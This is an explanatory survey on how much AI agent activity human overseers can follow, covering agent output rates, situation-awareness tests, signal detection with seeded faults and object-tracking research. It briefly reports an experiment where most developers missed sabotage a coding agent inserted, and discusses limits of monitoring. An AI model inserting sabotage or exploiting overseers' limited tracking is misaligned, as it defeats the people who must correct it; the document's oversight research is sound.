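# Measuring how much AI agent activity a human overseer can follow

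## What is measured and why it matters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, using tools to run commands, edit files, click through web pages and send messages. The agent's overseer is the person who watches this work and can stop or correct it. Overseers follow agents through logs, dashboards and live views, but they lose track of what the agents are doing when the agents work too fast, when there are too many of them or when the screen holds too much text. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to what people perceive, has well-tested methods for locating such limits. Human factors researchers have also long studied people who supervise drones, robots and control rooms. Measuring how much agent activity a person can follow means applying those methods to people who watch AI agents.

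*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scene in which a developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One session builds a frontend feature, another works on a backend bug, and the third writes tests. The backend session stops to ask for clarification while the others carry on. When the frontend session finishes, the developer reads the result and asks for a dark theme. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users in their own research organisation at Microsoft, and 8 said they usually ran three sessions. The most the interviewees had run at once was generally between three and eight, though one described handing small issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The interviewees also described failing to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and forgetting which session was working on which feature.

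A developer overseeing an AI agent has to follow its action stream, the sequence of steps it takes, as it happens. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers. In this data, a step is one call to the language model together with the tool calls that result. A user request leads on average to about 9 model calls and 11 tool calls and takes 4.3 minutes, although the median request takes 38 seconds.

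A trace is the recorded stream of an agent's actions. Claude Code and Codex both write one by default, timestamping every user message, tool call and tool result and storing the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The monitoring interface is the screen where the overseer sees the stream. The same stream can be shown as a scrolling terminal or as one status card per agent, so any limit on how much activity an overseer can follow depends on both the person and the interface.

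### Watching, approving and reviewing

In live monitoring, the agent keeps working while the overseer watches, so the agent sets the pace. In action approval, the agent stops before an action such as deleting a file and waits for a yes or no. In review afterwards, the overseer reads the output or the trace once the run is over. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, treats approval points as part of real-time monitoring, which makes sense if the question is when a person can intervene. It is better to measure the two separately, because overload causes different failures in each. An overloaded approver either lets a queue of waiting agents build up or starts approving actions without reading them, while an overloaded monitor loses track of what the agent is doing.

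The main burden of reviewing agent activity afterwards is the time it takes. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At an average adult reading speed, it would take half an hour to read the log and check the answer to one trivia question. But someone reading a finished log can go back over it. We are concerned here with the limit in live monitoring, where rereading one action means missing the next.

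Overseers also do a lot before a run starts, such as writing instructions, setting permissions and agreeing on a plan. This work changes how much they have to watch later, but it doesn't require them to keep up with an agent as it acts.

### How fast agents write and how fast people read

Comparing how fast agents write with how fast people read gives the simplest evidence that live monitoring has a limit. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median step ran at 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Long and colleagues convert this to about 5.3 tokens a second, using the rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of an English word. At these rates,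 Codex writes about 6.4 times as fast as an average adult reads, and Claude about 8.8 times as fast. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which widens the range to roughly 5 to 12 times.

This ratio overstates the problem in some ways. It holds only while the model is generating, and in the same logs tools take up 59.8% of the time an agent needs to answer a request. Dividing total output tokens (186.9 million) by total response time (2,783 hours) gives about 18.7 tokens a second, or 3.5 times reading speed. Some of that output is reasoning, which the overseer may never see. For Codex, reasoning makes up 41% of the tokens. Agents also spend 64% of session time waiting for the user, even when idle gaps longer than an hour are counted as one hour.

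In other ways the ratio understates how hard an agent is to follow. It counts what the model writes but not what the tools return. The median step produces 214 output tokens but takes in about 875 new tokens, including the results of earlier tool calls, and an overseer who wants to know whether a test passed has to read those results. Code is also slower to read than prose. Long and colleagues cite a blog post in which Blake Crosley estimates that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute while an agent writes 140 to 200, though a blog estimate deserves less weight than Brysbaert's meta-analysis. All of these figures are for one agent, and the developer in the scene has three.

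At these rates, an overseer cannot read everything an agent generates, but may need only one line in twenty. People can scan a text for particular words much faster than they can read it. Brysbaert recounts an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, which is about 14 tokens a second and still well short of a generating agent. The rate is more manageable when counted in actions. In the same data, 432,510 tool calls over 2,783 hours is about 2.6 calls a minute for each working agent, or 8 a minute for three. A person could plausibly follow 8 short, well-labelled events a minute, at least if they arrived evenly. They don't, because the median tool call is over in 0.3 seconds and a few run for many minutes. The comparison of rates therefore leaves open how much a person can follow on a well-chosen display.

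### What developers actually watch

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Live monitoring was rare. Most participants never sought out an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at logs tended to only glance at them. The developers relied instead on indirect signs that something was wrong, such as a run that took unusually long or a conversation with too many turns.

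The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight, and their habits varied a lot. One read and approved every line in serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was right.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants skipped live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch. Another possible reason, based on the interviews, is that watching was of little use. One participant found that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong did not correct it, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the interviewers, and all 17 described agents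 from mid-2025. The parallel sessions that Long and colleagues describe from June 2026 may well have changed these habits.

The fieldwork behind Passi and Singh's primer suggests the same thing. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions and then examines outputs, traces and logs, rather than watching continuously. The team's job is to benchmark agents, so this is probably weaker evidence than it sounds. Samir Passi also co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent.

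Checking only an agent's output can miss errors in its method, as one of the laboratory's cases shows. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the tolerance and passed. The team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

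Few people watch live, but measuring how much they could follow still matters for three reasons. First, Passi and Singh argue that small early mistakes compound during a run and can become expensive or irreversible, so finding a fault afterwards may be too late. Approval points also catch faults in time, but each one stops the agent, and an agent that needs permission for everything loses most of its value. Second, people may not watch because they don't need to or because they can't keep up. The interviews can't distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies, but a measurement could. Third, the EU AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to make sure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence. After the postponement of July 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools and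 from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Load, accuracy and the curve between them

To measure how much agent activity an overseer can follow, an experimenter increases the load in controlled amounts, for example by adding agents, actions per minute or items on the screen. From time to time, the overseer answers a question about what the agents are doing or have just done. Tracking accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the load threshold is the load at which tracking accuracy falls to a stated level, such as 79%.

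Testing what overseers can follow is harder than asking them whether they are keeping up, but probably more reliable. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (Elliott, Nothelfer and colleagues, 2020) warns that in memory experiments, asking viewers directly what they have retained produces severe bias and noise. Psychophysics instead infers people's ability from their right and wrong answers. The paper also cites a precedent for applying psychophysics to information displays, in which Rensink and Baldridge measured how much the correlation in two scatterplots must differ before people notice.

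The psychometric function is the curve that relates load to the probability of a correct answer. For a task that gets harder as load rises, it can take this form:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,[1 - F(\text{load})]$$

Here $F$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 at very light loads to 1 at very heavy ones. (In a classic experiment where a light gets brighter, performance improves as the quantity grows, so the formula uses $F$ instead of $1 - F$.) The curve falls from a ceiling of $1 - \lambda$, just below 100%, when $F$ is 0 to a floor of $\gamma$, which may be well above zero, when $F$ is 1.

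The floor, $\gamma$, is the guess rate, or the probability of answering correctly by chance. If an overseer is asked whether an agent is editing, testing or waiting for input, and the three answers are equally likely, an overseer who has lost track completely will still be right one time in three. If the task is to name the four agents out of eight that have changed a file, there are 70 possible sets, so the chance of guessing the whole set is 1/70. The floor is much higher if the experimenter instead gives credit for each agent correctly named, because a random pick of four gets two right on average.

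The gap at the top, $\lambda$, is the lapse rate, the probability of an error unrelated to load, such as pressing the wrong key. Lapses may be only one or two in a hundred, but they affect how the curve is fitted. If the analyst assumes that $\lambda$ is zero, they have to count a single slip at a very easy load as a failure to follow the agents. This makes the fitted curve too shallow and can put the threshold in the wrong place.

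A constructed example shows why comparing thresholds requires knowing the guess rate. Suppose an overseer watches eight agents, and the load is their total number of actions per minute. Let $F$ be a logistic curve with a midpoint of 30 actions per minute and a spread of 5, and let the lapse rate be 2%. The table gives the same overseer's expected accuracy on the two kinds of question.

| Actions per minute | Three-way question (γ = 1/3) | Naming four of eight (γ = 1/70) |
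|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 96% |
| 20 | 90% | 86% |
| 25 | 81% | 72% |
| 30 | 66% | 50% |
| 40 | 41% | 13% |
| 50 | 34% | 3% |

The 79% threshold is about 25.6 actions a minute for the three-way question and about 23 for the other, even though $F$ is the same in both columns. Nearly all of the 41% accuracy at 40 actions a minute comes from guessing, though it could be mistaken for partial understanding. In practice the two questions would probably also differ in difficulty, which would change $F$ and make raw percentages even harder to compare.

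### What has been measured on AI agents so far

Agent activity is fairly well documented. Zhu and colleagues' logs show how fast coding agents write, how often they act and how unevenly the actions arrive, at least for one group of developers who released their own data. Research on human overseers includes interviews about their habits and experiments on their performance. Long and colleagues tested their own dashboard on 16 developers, counting finished tickets and collecting ratings, but did not measure how accurately the developers verified the agents' work. They also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. This single rate doesn't show how detection changes with load.

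No published study seems to have varied the load on people watching language-model agents to find the point where their accuracy drops sharply. So there are also no estimates of guess rates or lapse rates for this kind of work, and no psychometric function for any monitoring interface that developers use. The closest laboratory task is multiple object tracking, in which people follow several marked items among identical moving ones, but it involves no text and no judgement about what an action means. Developers commonly run three sessions at once, but that number may reflect how much idle time they have as much as how many agents they can follow. Participants in Long and colleagues' study said they started extra sessions mainly to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting.

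## Deciding what counts as losing track

The load at which an overseer loses track depends on which question they have to answer. Someone watching several agents may be able to say what each one is doing but still miss most of the agents' mistakes. The experimenter therefore has to define losing track before measuring it.

Human factors researchers usually treat losing track as a matter of situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's three-level model, a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and all 14 referred to this model. Critics object that situation awareness is only a label for a mixture of mental processes. That dispute matters less here, as long as each test question has a definite right answer.

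### Four test questions

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to fix a login bug without changing the database, and an overseer is watching it alongside several other agents.

The easiest question is probably what the agent is doing now, such as editing a file, running tests or waiting. Unless it was a lucky guess, a correct answer shows that the overseer looked at the right part of the screen and understood it, but not that they know why the agent is doing it. If the agent spends half its time editing, an overseer who always answers "editing" will score 50%, well above the one in three expected from picking among these answers at random.

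Asking overseers what goal the agent is pursuing tests whether they understand how the current step fits into the work. For example, the agent might be running tests to reproduce the bug or to confirm a fix. The question has to be about a goal that changes during the run, because anyone who has read the instructions can answer "fixing the login bug" without watching. Answers are harder to mark than answers about which command the agent ran, which can be checked against the log. The agent's purpose has to come from its stated reasoning, which may be inaccurate, or from experts who label the recording beforehand. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the overseer knows if the agent is pursuing the goal by acceptable means.

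Asking what the agent did a minute ago tests whether the overseer noticed an action and remembered it. Overseers need to do both because the cause of a failure may lie several steps back. Several agents can take many actions in a minute, and the overseer may mix them up. A correct answer is good evidence that the overseer was following at the time, but an overseer who answers wrongly may have followed the action and then forgotten it.

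The hardest question is probably whether an action departs from the agent's instructions. If the agent alters a database table it was told not to change, the overseer has to notice the action, remember the restriction and see that the action breaks it. Answering this question correctly is the closest to an overseer's actual job. But a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps, or from not knowing enough about databases to recognise the change. A suspicious overseer will also catch more faults than a trusting one who follows the agent equally well.

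Nobody seems to have tested this order of difficulty on people watching AI agents, and the interface could change it. A scrolling terminal may still show what happened a minute ago, while a status card that updates in place shows only the present. None of the four questions tests projection, which would require asking what the agent will do next.

### Freezing the display or asking during the run

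There are two standard ways to ask someone such questions during a task. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the task at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks a batch of questions about the situation at that instant, then compares the answers with what was actually happening. With AI agents, the experimenter could pause a replayed run, blank the monitoring interface and check answers about current and recent actions against the log.

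In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions one at a time while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. The experimenter records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. The respondent can put off a question until they have time for it.

SAGAT tests what overseers remember, while SPAM tests whether they know the answer or can find it quickly. Someone who remembers nothing about an agent but knows where to look may do badly on SAGAT and well on SPAM. That may be an advantage of SPAM, because overseers at work can always look at the screen. But if they stay accurate by looking up every answer, overload can show only in their response times, and a threshold based on accuracy will miss it.

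SAGAT has the better evidence behind it. Moens and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 152 studies that compared conditions that should, in theory, produce different levels of awareness. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of them. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, with real freezes, large enough samples and separate analysis of each question or level of awareness. For SPAM, the figure was 64%. All these percentages assume that the expected differences were real, and they would be too high if studies that found no difference were less likely to be published. There is much less evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent scores. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency (how well the questions agree with one another, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72.

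Most of the evidence suggests that freezing a task to ask questions, as SAGAT does, is less disruptive than asking them while the task continues, as SPAM does. In the same meta-review, 6 of 15 studies that used SPAM found that it harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 studies that looked for such an effect with SAGAT found one. However, some reviews describe SAGAT as intrusive, and one construction study found SPAM less intrusive. For measuring a load threshold, I expect SPAM questions to matter more than occasional pauses, because answering them adds to the overseer's load. This would do the most harm when the overseer is already close to the limit, and would make the threshold look lower than it is.

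When people can postpone SPAM questions, they tend to answer when they are less busy, which is when they are least likely to have lost track. One remedy is to count any question left unanswered for more than, say, ten seconds as a failure.

SAGAT's main drawback is the time it takes. In the flight-simulator experiment in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants turned away from the displays to answer 38 written questions across six freezes. Each freeze lasted up to five minutes, so the pauses could total half an hour. The freezes also came at fixed points, after each exercise, although *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that SAGAT picks up differences better when the questions come at random times. The same article advises asking only clearly worded questions that are relevant to the operator's task and have plainly right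 or wrong answers.

SAGAT with one or two short questions per freeze is probably the better default for threshold experiments on replayed agent runs. SPAM makes more sense when nobody can pause the agents, as in live work.

### A continuous test of what an operator is trying to do

Neither technique shows the moment someone loses track. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) came closer by having supervisors report an operator's goal continuously. The operator, a person standing in for an automated system, used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. The supervisor sat at a separate screen showing the cursor and three moving targets in different colours. During each 90-second trial, the operator's target switched between the three paths at moments when the paths crossed, and the supervisor pressed a key to show which target the operator was following.

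Ten people aged 20 to 26 acted as supervisors under three displays. In one, they saw only the screen. In the other two, they also had a second joystick that moved with the operator's, which they either watched or felt with a hand resting on it. The joystick controlled the cursor's speed, so the operator's hand moved before the cursor had gone far, and the second joystick therefore gave extra information. Gilbert and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the trial during which the supervisor's choice was correct, and delay as the typical lag between a switch and the supervisor's response.

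| Display | Accuracy | Delay | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 s | 1.15 |
| Joystick visible | 84.7% | 0.56 s | 1.57 |
| Joystick felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s | 1.45 |

Accuracy differed significantly across the three displays, but the only significant pairwise difference was that participants were more accurate when they felt the joystick than when they saw it. Feeling the joystick also gave 1.7 percentage points higher accuracy than the screen alone, but that difference could be chance. Gilbert and colleagues report shorter delays with both joystick displays but give no significance test.

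The last column of the table shows that the operator did not perform equally well in all three conditions, partly because linking the joysticks added weight. This is a serious confound, because the operator's tracking accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the supervisors' performance. That makes sense, since it is hard to tell which target a badly aimed cursor is following. The operator was least accurate when the joystick was visible, which may explain some of that display's poor result, including its significant disadvantage against the felt joystick. Supervisors had also practised with the screen alone and with the felt joystick, but not with the visible one.

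The method is more useful than the result because the experimenters chose the target, so they always knew the right answer, and they collected responses throughout the trial without stopping it. Someone could run a similar test with AI agents by replaying recordings in which the goal changes at known times. Every display would have to show the same recordings to avoid the confound.

Accuracy and delay need separate analysis because a slow response lowers accuracy even when it is right. If the target had switched every 4.5 seconds, a delay of 0.61 seconds would by itself have counted as error for about 13% of the trial, roughly the whole error rate for the screen alone. An overseer who is always half a second behind hasn't lost track in the same sense as one who is following the wrong target.

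### Why the share of faults caught is misleading

To test whether overseers notice departures from instructions, an experimenter can place known faults, called seeded deviations, among the agent's actions. The experimenter needs to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of these faults that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound actions that the overseer flags as faulty. The hit rate alone is not enough, because an overseer who flags every action scores 100% without distinguishing faulty actions from sound ones.

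Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every action gives the overseer some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty actions look worse on average, but the impressions overlap. The overseer raises an alarm when the impression passes a certain level, known as the response criterion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions that faulty and sound actions make, measured in standard deviations. If $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

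$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and $c$ describes the criterion. The overseer is reluctant to raise an alarm if $c$ is positive and raises one readily if it is negative. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for this and other kinds of task.

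Suppose an overseer catches 40 of 50 seeded deviations and raises 5 false alarms on 50 sound actions. The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. The table compares this overseer, A, with three others. B's rates come from an exercise in *Signal Detection*, on the statistics teaching site WISE, and the rest are invented.

| Overseer | Faults caught | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
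|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| C | 26 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 75% | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| D | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 0 | – |

D has the highest hit rate and C has by far the lowest. But C distinguishes faulty actions from sound ones about as well as A does, and misses more faults only because C waits for stronger evidence before raising an alarm. C therefore mainly needs to raise alarms on weaker evidence, rather than to be retrained to recognise faults. The overall percentage correct is a better measure than the hit rate, but it still ranks C below B because it also depends on each overseer's criterion for raising an alarm.

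If three agents together carry out 8 actions a minute, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about 48 needless interruptions an hour. An overseer may raise fewer alarms in response as the load grows. The hit rate would then fall even if the overseer could still tell good actions from bad, and an experimenter who looked only at hits would conclude that the overseer had lost track. The experimenter can instead set the load threshold at the load where sensitivity, measured by d′, falls to a stated value. For someone with no bias toward or against raising alarms, 79% correct on equal numbers of faulty and sound actions corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6.

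Fifty actions of each kind are too few to separate A, B and C reliably, because the standard error of d′ is at least 0.3 for each. An overseer who catches every fault, as may happen at light loads, would have an infinite d′. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of alarms and 1 to the number of actions, for each kind of action. In a continuous stream, the experimenter must also decide beforehand how soon after a fault an alarm must come to count as a hit.

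*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for studying how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. Unfairness is harder to test than inaccuracy because the experimenter has to choose a standard of fairness before any response can count as a correct detection. The two online experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used the theory to study people checking information that an AI system had extracted. Changing the information people received before or during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors. Neither paper covers people following an agent's actions as they happen.

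### Following an agent and judging its work

Someone can know exactly what an agent is doing and still fail to see that it is wrong. If this happens often, a threshold based on tracking accuracy may be a poor measure of whether oversight works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this objection because its participants had time to examine an agent's work and often missed its mistakes anyway.

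The experiment had 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but were told in the instructions that passing did not guarantee correct code.

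Each round contained one task in each of three conditions. With no defect, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks. With a silent defect, the code was wrong but still passed. With a blatant defect, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In one task with a silent defect, code meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable also merged classes that ran back to back, and 1 of 12 participants fixed it. In another, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 fixed it.

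Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate rose from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round to 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. It also rose with self-rated skill in Python, from 17% among the 6 beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the 7 advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

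Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got with each silent defect. The 43 unresolved cases break down as follows:

- In 6, the participant relied only on the automatic checks.
- In 23, they did some generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example.
- In 5, they investigated a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.
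- In 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In most of these cases, the participant checked the work, but not in a way that would expose the fault. This supports the objection. A person who can see everything an agent has produced, and has time to study it, can still misjudge it.

Tracking is still necessary for live monitoring, though not sufficient. An overseer who hasn't noticed that an agent altered a database table can't stop the agent for that reason, however much they know about databases. Reviewing the work afterwards can succeed without tracking, because a well-chosen test can reveal a fault in the result even if nobody followed the steps. Most of the resolved defects in this experiment were found this way.

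Broader research fits this view. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance, which is consistent with awareness being one of several things that matter. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports four conditions for effective oversight listed by participants in a research seminar: access to the relevant information, the power to change the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. Tracking accuracy covers only part of the first. The load threshold is therefore best read as a rough upper limit. Live oversight is likely to fail above it, but staying below it doesn't guarantee success.

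Participants in this experiment missed 11 of the 12 timetable defects, even though they had no time pressure and did not have to watch several agents. Missing a fault like that in a fast-moving stream would therefore be almost no evidence about the effect of load. Experimenters who seed deviations should first show them, without time pressure, to people similar to their participants and keep only the deviations that most of these people recognise. Otherwise accuracy will start so low that it has little room to fall as load increases.

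The order of faults may also matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an obvious fault briefly makes people more alert. Spacing seeded deviations irregularly would help keep one from alerting participants to the next.

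The experiment is limited because the defects were artificial, the tasks were short, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the correct tasks, so readers can't calculate d′. Participants may have improved in the second round partly because they were more suspicious. One said the first results had made them suspect a trap. But suspicion alone would not have been enough, because a defect counted as resolved only if the participant fixed it.

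### Confidence, gaze and heart rate

Asking overseers whether they are keeping up, or inferring it from bodily measurements, would take less preparation than test questions and seeded faults, but the evidence for both substitutes is poor. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the silent defect remained. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones, a difference too small to be much use as a warning.

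Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and left the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not do measurably more checking than others.

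Self-ratings of situation awareness have similar weaknesses. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between the most widely used rating scale and scores on SAGAT or SPAM. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness more highly, regardless of how aware they were. Self-ratings can't identify the point at which an overseer loses track, but they may still be worth collecting because an overseer feeling overwhelmed is itself a problem.

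Gaze was no more reliable in the coding experiment. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and at first resolved defects seemed to be associated with fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), at 147 a minute compared with 167 for unresolved defects. But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who resolved one defect and not the other, so the apparent effect was probably due mostly to differences between people. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish resolved defects from unresolved ones, or correct tasks from faulty ones. They mainly showed that participants became calmer during the session.

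The clearest sign that participants had caught a defect was how long they spent on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent more of that time without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Neither measure transfers easily to live monitoring, where the agent sets the pace and the overseer may hardly type at all.

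Results from other fields are more encouraging but mixed. In the meta-review, 4 of 10 studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant found at least one significant correlation, as did 2 of 3 for heart rate. Three small sets of results for brain activity, measured by electroencephalography, were all positive. However, these signals also change with workload and stress, which rise when there is more to follow, whether or not the overseer has lost track. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at an agent's status but not that they understood it.

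A model that combined several signals might eventually do better. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes an attempt to predict air traffic controllers' awareness from eye movements and variations in heart rate. It used the controllers' answers to SPAM questions as the measure of their actual awareness, so even this approach needs test questions to establish what the signals mean.

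## Choosing which load to vary

After choosing a test question, the experimenter needs to choose which load to increase. The main options are the number of agents, the number of actions per minute, the detail shown for each action, the clutter on the screen, and how long the overseer has to remember past actions. On an ordinary dashboard, these rise together. A fourth agent adds more actions per minute, another card or window, more text, and another history to remember. If accuracy drops when that agent joins, the experimenter can't tell whether to slow the agents down, redesign the screen, or assign fewer agents.

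A flight simulation study shows how easily an experiment can vary more than one load at once. In *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), 26 undergraduates did two, three or four tasks at once for three minutes. The first two tasks were keeping a cursor on a moving aircraft and typing a number that appeared at the side of the screen. The third was monitoring four dials, and the fourth was counting groups of red dots. Under the heaviest load, participants followed the aircraft less closely and responded to the dials more slowly. But each step added a different kind of task, so performance may have dropped because counting dots is very distracting, not because there were more tasks. This didn't matter much for the study, which tested whether heart rate and brain activity reflect workload, but it would matter a lot to someone using the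 result to decide how many tasks a pilot can handle.

### Setting and recording each load

The easiest way to vary one load at a time is to replay recorded runs through the monitoring interface. The experimenter can then change the timing or the display while the agents' work stays the same. The table lists suggested ways to do this for each load.

| Load | How to change it | What to record | What to hold constant |
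|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Show eight agents and ask the overseer to follow two, four or six | Agents to follow, and agents that acted during the trial | Cards on screen, total actions per minute |
| Actions per minute | Shorten or lengthen the gaps between logged actions | Average rate, and the rate in the busiest ten seconds | Number of agents, words per action |
| Detail per action | Show a label, a one-line summary or the full command | Words per action | Rate, layout |
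| Clutter | Add or remove colours, icons and idle panels | Number of items, and a clutter score for screenshots | Everything the test questions ask about |
| Memory | Hide the history and ask about older actions | Seconds and number of actions since the event | Rate, number of agents |

Showing eight agents every time keeps the screen equally full whether the overseer has to follow two or six. The experimenter also has to choose whether to fix each agent's pace or the followed agents' combined pace. If each agent keeps its own pace, following more agents also means following more actions, which is closer to what happens when a developer opens another session. Fixing the combined pace better isolates the effect of the number of agents, but each agent then slows down as that number grows.

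Some of the other controls conflict. Suppose a terminal shows the last 10 actions. At 10 actions a minute, each stays visible for a minute, but at 40 it disappears after 15 seconds. As the speed changes, the experimenter can fix either how many actions are visible or how long each one stays, but not both. Fixing the number is more realistic for a terminal, though some of the apparent effect of speed will then come from overseers having to remember actions that have disappeared.

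Detail is an awkward load to vary first because too little of it also makes the agent's activity harder to follow. An overseer who sees only the word "edit" can't tell whether the agent changed a test or a database table. Accuracy will probably rise as the display adds useful detail and fall once there is too much to read, but the psychometric function assumes that more load always makes the task harder. As a rough upper limit, an overseer who does nothing but read, at the average speed of 238 words a minute, can read about 30 words per action when there are eight actions a minute. It makes sense to choose the level of detail in a pilot and then keep it fixed.

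### How many moving objects people can follow

Psychologists have mainly used multiple object tracking to study how many things a person can follow. Several identical shapes appear on a screen, a few flash to mark them as targets, and then all of them move around at random. Because the shapes are identical, a viewer who loses track of a target can't tell it from the others, which are called distractors.

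Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten moving crosses, of which one to five were targets to track. The students had to keep their eyes on a square in the centre and press a key when a target briefly turned into a solid square, but not when another cross did. With five targets, they responded correctly 85.6% of the time, and individual error rates ranged from 6% to 28%. They were slower and less accurate than with fewer targets. The experiment didn't test more than five targets, so it showed a gradual decline but no breaking point.

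One way to do the task would be to move attention quickly from target to target, updating a mental list of where each one is. Pylyshyn and Storm used the speeds and distances in a second experiment, along with generous assumptions about how fast attention moves, to calculate that this strategy would be right about 40% of the time at most. Participants scored 87%. They took this as support for a theory that vision has a small number of pointers, each of which stays attached to an object as it moves. Later experiments often found a limit of about four objects, which would make sense if people had about four pointers.

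Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that the number of objects people can track depends on speed. Observers adjusted the speed of 16 identical circles until they could only just follow all the targets among them for about five seconds. For the 12 observers analysed, this top speed fell with every added target from one to eight, including a 30% drop from one target to two. If people had four pointers that worked independently, it should have stayed the same up to four targets and then dropped. Extrapolating the curve to a standstill gave a maximum of about eight objects, while at the highest speeds people could follow only one.

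The observers in this experiment set their own limits, and when they later tracked objects at the speeds they had chosen, they were right about 94% of the time, whatever the number of targets. People are poor at rating their own situation awareness, but these observers probably judged well because they could make the targets change colour again at any moment and see whether they had lost any, an immediate check that overseers rarely get.

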